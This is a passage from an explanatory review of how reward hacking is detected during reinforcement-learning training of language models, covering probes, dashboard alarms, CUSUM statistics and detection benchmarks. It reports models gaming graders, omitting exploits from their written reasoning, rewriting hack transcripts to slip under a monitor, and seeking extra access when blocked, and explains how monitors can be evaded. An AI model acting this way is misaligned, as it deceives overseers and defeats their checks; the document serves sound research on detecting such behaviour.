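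Counting flags per batch helps only later in the run. The flagged share normally varies by about 1.4 percentage points from batch to batch, so hacks must reach about 5% of rollouts to raise it by three times that amount. In the two-behaviour model with very large groups and takeover at step 100, this happens at step 87, whereas a check with no false positives could find the exploit at step 69.

A check on the output alone can often detect a hack. A text search finds any response that redefines `run_tests()`, and a program can compare a final answer with one leaked in the prompt. When the output already shows the hack, a linear probe adds little, however high its detection score. A probe would be more useful for hacks that leave no visible trace, but a policy may rarely sample those, so experiments with simple loopholes give researchers few chances to test probes on them. A fair evaluation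 would compare the probe with the best available output check.

PRIME's activation probes partly avoid this objection because they measure how the policy responds internally to a fixed solution, before it writes an answer. For each of the three abilities, Beigi and colleagues subtracted the average activation on low-scoring examples from the average on high-scoring ones, giving a direction they could track through the run. The probes detected the abilities at steps 22, 43 and 96, only four to seven steps before the abilities crossed their thresholds in the policy's answers. For most teams, asking the policy the questions would give a warning nearly as early, and the results would be much easier to interpret.

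The directions also came from the checkpoint at step 200, when hacking was already common, so they weren't available at step 22 of that run. A team might be able to reuse directions from a previous run. Removing all three directions from the model's activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed its coding accuracy, from 61% to 59%. This suggests that the directions play a part in producing hacks, although removing them isn't a full solution because ordinary failures increased.

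### When training penalises written reasoning

A policy's written reasoning is often the easiest place to spot a hack, because the policy may describe what it is about to do. But in experiments by Beigi and colleagues, what the policy wrote during training omitted about a third of the exploit reasoning that they could elicit with direct questions.

Penalising reasoning that mentions a hack makes the reasoning less useful for detecting hacks. Suppose two rollouts in a group of sixteen hack the grader and the other fourteen fail. One hack is mentioned in the rollout's reasoning and loses half its reward, while the other is not mentioned and keeps all of it. Under GRPO, the unmentioned hack gets an advantage of +3.44 and the mentioned one +1.54. Training reinforces both, so hacking spreads, but it more strongly reinforces the hack that a reader of the reasoning would miss. If the penalty removed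 the whole reward, only the unmentioned hack would have a positive advantage.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related wording in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
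| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An engineer who plotted hack-related wording would have seen the problem appear to shrink by more than half while it grew. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the associated features did, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number not mentioned would have risen from 11 to 46.

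In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader, the amount of hack-related wording stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the first run. A team that monitors reasoning should therefore check that no part of the reward depends on it, including any judge that reads the full response. Plotting hack-related wording beside a measure taken from the solutions alone also helps, since the two moved in opposite directions in the first run.

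## Reports from people who run training

Unlike researchers who plant an exploit, engineers running ordinary training usually don't know what to look for, so they rely on dashboards and on reading samples. Verma (2026) makes the most explicit case that dashboards warn early, writing in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* that most failed runs show signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. The book draws on runs on two eight-GPU machines, covering mathematics, question answering with a Wikipedia search tool, and software repair.

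### Alarm lines and failure signatures

Verma's dashboard has five panels: entropy, reward (its mean and its standard deviation), KL from the reference policy, the size of the gradient, and the share of outputs that a program can't parse. Three of the warnings concern signals already familiar from the experiments:

- entropy below 0.10 for about ten consecutive steps
- KL above about 0.5
- reward standard deviation falling towards zero

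Verma calls the numbers starting points and advises setting them before the run. A catalogue of failures then lists the signs of each and the steps at which it usually appears.

| Failure | Signs | Usual steps | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, reward standard deviation goes to zero, responses in a group become identical, KL spikes | 20–50 | No |
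| Length bias | Median length climbs while correctness levels off, and each correct answer takes more tokens | 100–200 | Not necessarily |
| Repetition hacking | Reward holds or rises, KL rises, text turns into loops or nonsense, a separate judge's score falls | 50–150 | Yes |
| Reference drift | Reward rises, KL climbs without limit, held-out score falls | 100–300 | Yes, in Verma's account |

Most of the other entries are also breakdowns or bugs, such as groups that all earn the same reward, or numerical instability in models that route each token to a few specialised sub-networks. The 30-to-100-step claim is therefore mostly about runs that stop working. In both hacking rows, a score that training doesn't use distinguishes a hack from progress. KL rises in both, but it also rises when a policy learns the task.

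The KL threshold of 0.5 is hard to apply because the dashboard chapter doesn't give its unit. If it means nats per response, an exploit that started at 0.1% of rollouts would cross the threshold at a hack share of about 13%, provided nothing else about the policy changed. But learning to solve a hard problem without hacking can take several nats on that prompt, so a healthy run would also cross it easily. If it means nats per token, a 400-token response would have to drift by 200 nats to reach the threshold.

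The catalogue's first remedy for length bias also looks wrong. The remedy is to average the loss within each response before averaging over responses, but Liu and colleagues identified this division by length as the cause of long wrong answers in GRPO. An engineer who responds to a length alarm this way could make the problem worse. Verma lists Dr. GRPO, which removes the division, as an alternative.

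### The lines applied to Verma's own runs

The fastest collapse in the book happened in a 14-billion-parameter model learning to fix real software bugs. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and responses shrank to about four tokens. If the fall was steady, entropy fell below 0.10 at step 25, and the ten-step rule would have triggered around step 34, after the collapse was complete. For the rule to give 30 steps of warning, the reward curve would have had to hold up until step 64.

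The step ranges that the catalogue gives as typical are also imprecise. It places late collapse between steps 80 and 200, but the log of its example, the fifth software run, records a collapse at steps 18 to 22.

Low entropy also led Verma to stop a good run. The run was training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with two stabilising methods combined, and an entropy rule ended it at around step 50, when validation accuracy was 58.6%. After Verma later resumed it, accuracy reached 64.5% at step 60 and 65.3% at step 70. The stabilised runs in this family reached entropies of 0.05 to 0.08, so the 0.10 threshold would have flagged them too. Entropy similarly fell towards zero as accuracy rose in the ordinary runs of Cui, Zhang and colleagues.

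A 32-billion-parameter mathematics run is a similar counterexample for the reward line. Its loss was zero on 70% of steps, which Verma attributes to groups whose rollouts all earned the same reward. The standard deviation of reward within groups was therefore zero on most steps, but the model learned steadily from the rest.

These two false alarms occurred in successful runs, but they don't establish a false-alarm rate. Neither the dashboard chapter nor the failure catalogue reports how many healthy runs crossed each warning threshold.

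The sixth software run shows the opposite error. To give the policy some signal, Verma had added rewards for response length, commands run, output produced and changes to files. The policy learned to produce activity that earned these rewards, which Verma compares to reward hacking, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. When Verma stopped the run at step 146, entropy was about 0.30, three times the alarm level, and mean reward had stayed between about 0.18 and 0.20 since step 16.

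### A hack that came before the break

Verma's clearest case of hacking is a search agent with 4 billion parameters. Its reward added a score for overlap with the correct answer to a score for grounding, which measured whether the answer's words appeared in the retrieved text. It subtracted penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. Each part counted whether or not the answer was right, so the agent could earn more reward by improving its grounding score and avoiding penalties, even as its answers got worse.

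The book's introduction describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The run's record gives a different order of events.

| Step | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| 500 | Training score rising, held-out accuracy 26.8% |
| 1,000 | Training score about 0.50, held-out accuracy 19.9% |
| 1,302 | Collapse, with responses growing until the length limit cut them off |
| 1,416 | Collapse again, after Verma doubled the length limit |

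Accuracy had already fallen by a quarter at step 1,000, some 300 steps before the run broke down. A sign that appeared 30 to 100 steps before the breakdown would have come between steps 1,202 and 1,272. That would have been early enough to warn of the breakdown, but at least 200 steps late as a warning of the hack.

The drop in accuracy is uncertain. Verma's search project at first used validation sets of about 36 questions for each benchmark. If both averages came from six such sets, and the errors were independent, the drop of 6.9 points is about 1.7 standard errors. The later collapse makes a real decline more plausible, but an engineer at step 1,000 wouldn't have known about it.

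Verma proposes turns per question as another leading signal for search agents. In four runs with a different way of combining the reward's parts, the turn count became erratic about 15 steps before reward fell. Verma suggests an alarm at 1.5 times the usual count. The evidence is thin, because the summary describes only one of the four runs as crashing or unstable, while the others failed or didn't learn. The alarm would probably also have missed the hack above, because at step 1,000 that agent was making only about one search per question.

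A new reward ended the hacking. Verma multiplied the behavioural terms by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and rises to 0.73 for a perfect one. This removed most of the reward for answers that looked careful but were wrong.

### When to stop a run

Verma also warns against stopping too soon. In these runs, reward trailed real capability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so a short flat stretch is little reason to stop. Verma suggests measuring the delay by shifting the training curve against the held-out curve until they correlate best. However, if both curves rise steadily, they correlate strongly at almost any shift. In a hacked run, the two curves move in opposite directions, so there is no delay to find.

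After the mistaken stop, Verma designed a monitor that stops a run only when entropy is low, reward standard deviation is low and the held-out score isn't improving. Low entropy alone produces only a warning. This rule would not have stopped the 30-billion-parameter run, whose accuracy was still rising.

But the same rule misses a typical hack. The book's sample code returns "continue" when reward is rising, entropy is healthy and the held-out score is falling. Verma correctly says elsewhere to stop and audit the reward when this pattern appears, so a team that copies the code needs to add that as a separate rule.

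Even a gap between reward and held-out score doesn't prove hacking. Verma describes three other causes:

- **Mismatched prompts.** Training and evaluation format the prompt differently. Unparseable answers are then common in evaluation and absent in training.
- **Training on the wrong text.** The loss includes text that tools returned, so the model learns to recite it.
- **Forgetting.** Training every weight of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics improved its first-attempt accuracy on that material but cut its score on a harder competition, with extended reasoning switched on, from 45.8% to 22.2%.

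A held-out test avoids most of this ambiguity if it uses the same kind of task, the same prompt format, and a grader the policy can't exploit.

### A variance alarm in software

Verma treats a falling spread in reward as the danger sign, but *Reward hacking proxy*, a documentation page for the training-monitoring library rlwatch, treats a rising spread as the sign of a hack, on the grounds that some samples exploit the scorer while others don't. By default, rlwatch's detector ignores the first 50 steps and calculates a fixed baseline variance from the next 20. It issues a warning when reward variance exceeds three times the baseline and a critical alert at six times.

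With pass-or-fail rewards, these defaults work only in a narrow range. The variance of such rewards can't exceed 0.25, so it can never triple if the policy passes between about 9% and 91% of the time during the baseline steps. The table shows how far the pass rate must rise to trigger each alert.

| Pass rate during the baseline | Warning | Critical alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 2% | 6% | 14% |
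| 5% | 17% | Never |
| 20% | Never | Never |

Wong and colleagues' Qwen runs started at about 20%, so the alarm would not have gone off at any point during the takeover. On a very hard task, an honest improvement from 2% to 6% would set it off. rlwatch's suggested multiplier is higher for sparse pass-or-fail rewards, which would reduce those false alarms but further narrow the range in which the alarm works.

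Reward models with continuous scores suit the detector better. Suppose honest scores have a variance of $v$, and exploits make up a share $p$ of responses, with the same variance but an average that is $\delta$ standard deviations higher. The total variance is

$$v\,\big[1 + p(1-p)\,\delta^2\big]$$

A warning requires $p(1-p)\,\delta^2$ to exceed 2, where $p$ is the hack share and $\delta$ is how many standard deviations the exploit adds to the score. An exploit that adds five standard deviations triggers the warning at a hack share of about 9%. One that adds three triggers it at 33%, and one that adds less than about 2.8 never triggers it. An exploit that adds a moderate amount to the score, as padding often does, would therefore go unnoticed.

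The frozen baseline is a problem in fast runs. rlwatch can't raise an alarm before step 71, but the models Wu and Tang trained were producing working exploits from about step 25, so rlwatch would probably have taken its baseline from a policy that was already hacking.

The library also applies Hartigan's dip test to up to 200 stored rewards and warns when the p-value falls below 0.05, so ordinary pass-or-fail rewards will often trigger the warning. The page gives no measured detection or false-alarm rates for either check. It does have sound advice for handling an alert, which is to read the responses, find the exploit, and then repair the reward or add a check that rejects the exploit.

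### What laboratories disclose

Anthropic rolled back three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after signs of reward hacking, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The rollback shows that a developer will discard expensive frontier training because of such signs. The three-day figure isn't a lead time, which would have to be calculated from the step at which hacking took hold and the step at which someone noticed.

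Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes how the company monitored a model's training. Before training, the company checked the environments for exploitable rewards and for prompts that didn't match the behavior being rewarded. These checks led to numerous fixes but missed some faulty environments, and the company hasn't measured how effective they are. During training, a monitor examined individual episodes (single agent runs or responses). It found some reward hacking similar to that seen in earlier models, as well as attempts by the model to gain more access when its execution environment blocked it.

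Anthropic tested the monitor on a varied set of realistic hacks. It caught about 90% of them often enough that the company would have rated them a severe issue had they appeared in training. The misses included:

- doing only the part of a task that the grader checks, or seeking out tasks that offer easy points
- stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepts it
- trying to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitor classed as inefficiency
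- a hack that the prompt had explicitly permitted, a technique meant to stop bad habits from spreading beyond training

The first two are especially hard to spot because the responses can look like ordinary work. The grading and monitoring models may also both overrate confident responses, a bias that Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in reward models.

Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught. One attempt lowered detection rates by 1–60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because the company doesn't train the model against the monitor.

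A technical error did put some pressure on the model's written reasoning, because the code that computed the reward had access to it in about 8% of training episodes. In a small Google experiment, such pressure made hacks less likely to appear in the reasoning, so a monitor that relies on reasoning could miss more of them. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected Mythos Preview.

The 90% figure measures coverage of known hacks, not how many steps pass between a hack's first appearance and its detection. The update also gives no false-alarm rate for honest episodes. Monitoring had found hacks that loosely resembled the risky actions the model later took inside the company, but Anthropic couldn't tell how they would generalise and didn't know the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally.

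Every sign listed in the training section is a behaviour in individual episodes or a flaw in an environment. The section doesn't mention policy entropy, KL divergence, response length or reward variance. Anthropic redacted parts of the section to protect intellectual property, so the company may plot these metrics without saying so.

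## Measuring lead time and false alarms

Measuring an alarm's lead time and false-alarm rate requires runs in which it is known when the hack began, similar runs without a hack, and rules fixed before anyone sees the results.

### A fair test

Test designers first need to write down an onset rule that specifies a single event, such as takeover, and how to date it.

The alarm's threshold has to come from runs other than the ones used to test it. Suppose a researcher has six hacked runs and six clean ones, and tries five signals in both directions with twenty smoothing windows, which makes 200 versions. A version that responds only to noise has a 1 in 924 chance of ranking all six hacked runs above all six clean ones. If all 200 versions responded only to noise and were independent, the chance that at least one would produce this perfect ranking would be 19%.

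A useless alarm can score well on hacked runs, even with a matching window, which limits how long after an alarm the event can occur and still count. Hacking took over within about 80 to 100 steps in every *Steering RL Training* run without countermeasures, so an alarm that always fires at step 50 would have given 30 to 50 steps of warning each time. The test must also include clean runs, because this alarm would fire in every one of them.

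The best clean runs keep the loophole open, like the four that Wong and colleagues got from easier problems.

### Base rates

An alarm that rarely fires falsely at any one step can still do so in many runs. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% at each step and steps are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. In a 400-step run it is 33%. Real signals tend to stay high or low for many steps, so false alarms cluster in fewer runs than this calculation predicts. A team should therefore measure the rate per run on whole runs instead of calculating it from the rate per step.

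Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its false alarm rate per run is fairly low. Suppose 10 of every 100 runs involve reward hacking, and a detector fires in 90% of those runs and 20% of clean ones. It fires in 9 hacked runs and 18 clean ones, so only a third of its alarms are correct. The absence of an alarm is more reliable, because only one of the 73 runs without an alarm involves hacking.

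If a second detector with the same error rates had to agree before an alarm was raised, 8.1 hits and 3.6 false alarms would remain, so 69% of alarms would be correct. This assumes the two detectors make independent mistakes. But entropy, KL divergence and response length all change during ordinary learning, so detectors based on them would often raise false alarms together.

The base rate also affects how to read published scores. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six checks into one detector for Atari games, simulated robots and similar tasks. Experts labelled 2,156 training episodes and found hacking in 21.3% of them. The detector caught 81.7% of the hacks, and 78.4% of the episodes it flagged contained hacking. These figures imply that it flagged about 6% of the episodes without hacking. At the same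 rates, if only 1% of episodes contained hacking, about 12% of its alarms would be correct.

Shihab and colleagues chose thresholds by cross-validation and tested the detector on held-out combinations of environment and algorithm, which is good practice. But the detector fired, on average, 9 to 15 episodes after hacking began. Two of its checks, including the one whose removal hurt performance most, also require the true reward.

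A perfect record on a few clean runs is weak evidence. If the false-alarm rate per run is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ clean runs is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean runs, none with a false alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
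| 299 | 1% |

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

An alarm that looks at one reading at a time can react to a single odd batch and overlook a small change that lasts. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence over many steps. Let $z_t$ be the signal at step $t$, in standard deviations above its normal level. Then

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

and the alarm fires when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The slack $k$ pulls the sum down under normal conditions, and the floor at zero discards old evidence.

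In this example, $k=0.5$, $h=4$, and the sum is zero after step 100. Readings of 0.2, −0.4, 1.5, 0.9, 2.1 and 1.6 at steps 101 to 106 give sums of 0, 0, 1.0, 1.4, 3.0 and 4.1. The alarm fires at step 106, although no single reading was extreme.

The usual measure of false alarms for such a rule is the average run length, the mean number of steps before it fires when nothing has changed. At each step, classical CUSUM adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the reading's likelihood under the post-change distribution divided by its likelihood under the pre-change distribution. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model has reasoned for long enough, states the standard guarantee that a threshold of $\log\gamma$ makes the average run length at least $\gamma$. The delay after a real change is roughly the threshold divided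 by the KL divergence of the post-change distribution from the pre-change distribution.

For an average run length of 1,000 steps, the threshold is 6.9 nats. If a normally distributed signal shifts by one standard deviation, each step adds 0.5 nats on average, so the alarm takes about 14 steps. If the signal shifts by half a standard deviation, the alarm takes about 55 steps. In the two-behaviour model with very large groups, an exploit goes from 10% to 50% of rollouts in eight steps, so CUSUM helps only if the signal shifts a lot or starts shifting early.

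*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that a limit on the average run length alone still allows many false alarms to occur early in a run. For example, a rule that fires at step 1 in half of clean runs and at step 1,999 in the rest has an average run length of exactly 1,000, though only half of those runs reach step 1,000 without a false alarm.

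*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives a detector with a stronger guarantee. For a threshold $A$, the average run length is at least $A$, and the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ steps is at most $m/A$. Setting $A=8{,}000$ keeps that chance at or below 5% in a 400-step run. The same bound holds for classical CUSUM with a threshold of $\log A$, which is 9.0 nats here. For a shift of one standard deviation, the delay grows only from about 14 steps to 18.

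These guarantees assume a stable baseline before the change, which training doesn't provide. Entropy fell in all 11 of the ordinary runs of Cui, Zhang and colleagues, so a CUSUM on raw entropy would have fired in clean runs too. One remedy is to compare each reading with the average across clean runs at the same step, which requires several clean runs of the same recipe.

The classical form also assumes that readings are independent. The methods in *E-detectors* (2022) control the average run length without that assumption, but a team must still specify what counts as normal. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a CUSUM whose scores depend on earlier text. It does not claim a formal guarantee, and states that its false alarms need to be calibrated and reported from experiments. The same applies to an alarm on training curves, particularly reward curves.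 *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that noise in reward sequences can make detectors less stable and delay detection.

### Runs that end before any hack

A run that ends at step 400 without reward hacking might have started hacking at step 450 if training had continued. Statisticians call such a run censored, because it shows only that any onset would come after step 400.

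Deng and colleagues use the final step as the onset of a clean run in their 325-run dataset. This is workable for comparing recipes but would distort a test of alarms, because an alarm at step 380 of a clean 400-step run would count as a hit with 20 steps of warning. It is safer to leave an alarm unscored if its matching window extends past the end of the run. In this example, a 50-step window would exclude alarms after step 350.

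A team that stops every flagged run never learns which ones would have hacked, so it can't calculate a false-alarm rate from its records. It could estimate the rate by letting a random fraction of flagged runs continue.

### Six planted hacks with known dates

CHERRL is the closest thing to a fair test. In this environment, Wang, Hao and colleagues added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's rubric score when a response contained a planted feature, which was either particular words, a warm tone, self-praise or a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and health questions (HealthBench), and a second judge checked each response for the feature. Hacking occurred in every setting except tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, perhaps because those features were too rare for the policy to find in time.

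The onset dates are based on twelve pairs of thresholds. Each pair requires the average gap between the total reward and the rubric score to reach 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, and the feature to appear in 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the responses that score at least 0.99.

The gap is half the share of responses that earn the bonus, so its thresholds correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of responses. The onset therefore falls between the first exploit and takeover. The rule doesn't require the rubric score to have fallen, so a detector that fires at the onset could still fire before the score drops.

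In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the feature went with task success early in training.

| Dataset and feature | Odds ratio | Onset, with range over thresholds | Date from the best agent | Date from the step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 | None |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 | None |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
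| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 | None |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

A larger bonus made hacking start earlier. In the HealthBench words setting, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70.

Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly. In the HealthBench words run, the feature went from 20% to 60% prevalence in 18 steps, so a warning 15 steps late would have come after most of the rise. The format run was much slower, probably because the format was hard for the model to produce. When prompted for it directly, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

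### Dating a hack from a finished log

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built a detection agent, RHDA, and tested it on the six hacked runs. The agent is a language model that can read any training step, compute statistics, run Python code and track hypotheses. It receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and total reward, but not the separate scores from the two judges. It typically compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, and narrows down when the shortcut appeared.

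They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on several models. The simplest detectors were step-by-step monitors, which looked at 16 evenly spaced steps and judged three responses from each in isolation.

| Detector | Total error in steps | Dates compared with the onset | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 4 late, 2 early | 0 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 4 late, 2 early | 0 |
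| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 6 late | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 3 late, 2 early, 1 exact | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 3 late, 3 early | 0 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 5 late, 1 early | 0 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 217, over three runs | 1 late, 2 early | 3 |
| Step-by-step monitor that also sees the reward | 300, over three runs | 1 late, 2 early | 3 |

The best agent dated the onsets well. Of its 120 steps of error, 82 came from the format run, where the onset is uncertain by 142 steps. It dated two onsets too early, by only 5 and 6 steps.

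The much earlier dates from some weaker detectors are poor evidence of early warning. Claude Code with Haiku dated one self-praise hack 302 steps too early because it mistook growing response length for the hack. The step-by-step monitor dated the other self-praise hack 146 steps early, but when the researchers repeated the test, its dates for the same run typically varied by about 160 steps, compared with 8 for the best agent.

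Every detector had the complete log, so none of these dates is when an alarm would have been raised during the run. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which applies CUSUM to the entropy of prompts, estimates the start of a change as the last time the sum was reset to zero before the alarm. In the CUSUM example, that is step 102, but an engineer watching the run would not have received an alarm until step 106.

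RHDA depends even more on later data, because it checks that a suspected shortcut persists after it appears. When limited to very few tool calls, it often placed the onset near the end of the log, where the shortcut was most obvious. In a development run with a weaker model, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and dated a hack that began at step 116 to step 631. An agent watching the run live at step 116 would have had no later checkpoints to compare.

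A live test would give the agent the log up to step 10, then up to step 20, and so on, and record when the agent first raised an alert. At about five cents per analysis, 60 analyses would cost around $3. But each analysis adds another chance of a false alarm. If the agent wrongly reports a hack in 1% of clean logs, and its errors are independent, 60 analyses would produce at least one false alarm in 45% of clean runs.

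RHDA's false-alarm rate is unknown. Every log in the test contained a hack, so the test would not penalize a detector that always reports one. The appendices contain training curves for the two settings where no hacking occurred, but no detector results for them. The researchers could have tested RHDA on both, since it can finish without raising an alert. Even if it had raised no alert on either, a false-alarm rate of 78% would still have been plausible.

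### Seven attempts to grow a hacker

A test also needs enough hacked runs, and a planted loophole doesn't guarantee them. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes seven failed attempts to produce a hacked run. The attempts used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to play Wordle with a closed list of 156 words. The true score rewarded solving the puzzle in fewer turns, while the flawed proxies rewarded coloured tiles.

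The first attempts mostly made the model better at Wordle, and exploiting the proxy earned only about 0.03 to 0.04 more than playing normally. The author then increased the reward for letters in the wrong place and added up the score over turns, so that longer games earned more reward. This raised the advantage of exploiting the proxy to about 1.2, but the policy still didn't end up hacking, even after the author removed the KL penalty.

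In the sixth attempt, a hack appeared and then faded. Late in training, the policy stretched its games to six turns, the maximum, and its reward rose. By the end, its games were back to fewer than four turns. An alarm during the long games would count as a hit if the test judges onset at individual steps, but as a false alarm if it judges only the final model. Test designers need to decide in advance how to count such cases.

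Fine-tuning the model on games from a scripted player that exploited the proxy eventually produced models that hacked the proxy too. One solved 64.5% of puzzles, up from 53.0%, but took so many turns that its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. These models are useful for testing whether a detector flags a hacking model, but not for measuring lead time, because the hack didn't emerge during reinforcement learning and so has no onset.

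Selecting hacked models by their test results can also pick out models whose scores fell by chance. One candidate passed the author's check for hacking because its true score had fallen by 0.051. Two repetitions of the same recipe gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002, and the author withdrew the result. The more runs a team screens, the more it will mislabel as hacked by chance, so each apparent case needs confirming with new evaluation data.

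The post also shows why clean comparison runs should change as much as hacked ones. Its main alarm reweighted logged games from a trusted policy by how likely the new policy was to make the same guesses, then measured the effective fraction that were still informative about the new policy. This fraction was 0.64 for a harmless variant and 0.00 for all three hacking models in this test. But a model that had become much better at Wordle scored 0.03, below the alarm line of 0.05, which was a false alarm. A model that had got worse at both the proxy and the true task scored 0.12 and didn't trigger the alarm.

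For a stricter comparison, the paper adjusted a harmless policy until it was about as far from the trusted policy as one of the hackers was. None of six diagnostics then passed a preset test of whether they tracked hacking more closely than distance. A simpler measure did separate the groups. The share of guesses that the trusted policy would almost never make was at most 5% for harmless policies and 15–16% for hackers. But the hackers all exploited the same proxy, and the paper didn't test a harmless policy with unusual word preferences.

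### Alarms that influence the run

A detector's error rates describe the runs on which they were measured. They can change once the team acts on the alarm, and how much they change depends on what the team does.

Stopping a single run puts no training pressure on the signal, but repeatedly stopping and restarting selects for runs that the detector misses. Suppose a loophole makes every run hack, and the detector catches 90% of hacked runs. A team that changes the random seed and restarts after each alarm will get a run that raises no alarm after about ten attempts, and that run will also be hacked. Choosing the checkpoint or recipe with the fewest alarms has a milder version of the same effect.

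Penalising suspected hacks affects what training reinforces at every update. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks and the penalty removes their whole reward. If the misses are random, no kind of hack has an advantage over another, and the average reward for hacking falls sharply. If the detector always misses hacks written in a certain style, those hacks keep their full reward and training reinforces them. That style starts as 10% of all hacks. Once it makes up 90%, the same detector catches only 10% of hacks.

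Experiments by Wong and colleagues support this account. Simulated monitors with random errors suppressed hacking as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of its performance during training. Dropping flagged responses from the update, instead of penalising them, stopped the policy from learning to change its activations to evade a probe, but the policy could still exploit mistakes that the probe had made from the start.

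Keeping a second monitor out of the reward is a sensible but incomplete precaution. When a policy learned to evade one judge, other judges it had never trained against also became less accurate. The second monitor's error rates therefore need to be measured again during the run, on responses from the current policy that people or a trusted check have labelled.

Wang, Tian and colleagues' survey describes monitoring during training as adversarial and recommends signals that are harder to game than length or formatting. Developers can also put pressure on a signal by accident, for example by including the model's reasoning in the reward computation. A test of alarms should therefore report results separately for signals used only to monitor the run and signals that influenced it.

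### A benchmark that could be built

Existing environments supply most of what is needed to measure lead time and false alarms. Reward hacking takes over quickly in runs with the `run_tests()` loophole. With CHERRL's planted biases, it takes over more slowly and starts at widely varying times. Varying the difficulty of the problems or the rarity of the planted feature would produce some runs without reward hacking even though the loophole is open. Matching runs with the loophole closed would show how each signal behaves during ordinary learning.

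Sixty clean runs would show a false-alarm rate below about 5% if none of them set off the alarm. Deng and colleagues' runs took about 28 GPU-hours each, so 60 clean and 60 hacked runs of that size would take roughly 3,300 GPU-hours. Each run would need to log entropy, KL divergence, response lengths, within-group reward variance and the scores of several held-out reward models, and to save every response. A hidden check would date the first exploit, takeover and downturn in each run, giving a range wherever the date depends on the threshold.

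Detector builders would set their thresholds on some environments and submit the finished detector for testing on others. At each step it would see only the log up to that point. The benchmark would then report four numbers for each event:

- the share of hacked runs in which an alarm came before the event and within the window
- the median lead time, with missed runs counted as having none
- the share of clean runs with a false alarm
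- the number of false alarms per 1,000 clean steps

A baseline alarm that fires at the same training step in every run would help interpret the results. The step should be chosen on the development runs. A signal that performs no better than this baseline may only be tracking how long training has lasted.

The other is reading responses at random. If a reader checks $n$ responses per step and recognises every exploit, the chance of having found one by step $t$ is

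$$1-\prod_{s\le t}(1-p_s)^n$$

where $p_s$ is the hack share at step $s$. The table applies this to the two-behaviour model, with an exploit that starts at 0.1% of rollouts and takes over at step 100.

| Responses read per step | Half of runs caught by (very large groups) | 95% of runs caught by (very large groups) | Half of runs caught by (groups of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 88 | step 99 | step 99 |
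| 5 | step 58 | step 86 | step 74 |
| 20 | step 26 | step 60 | step 29 |

Reading five responses per step would give a median warning of 42 steps with very large groups and 26 with groups of 16. That is hard for an alarm based on batch averages to match, because the averages barely change while the exploit is this rare.

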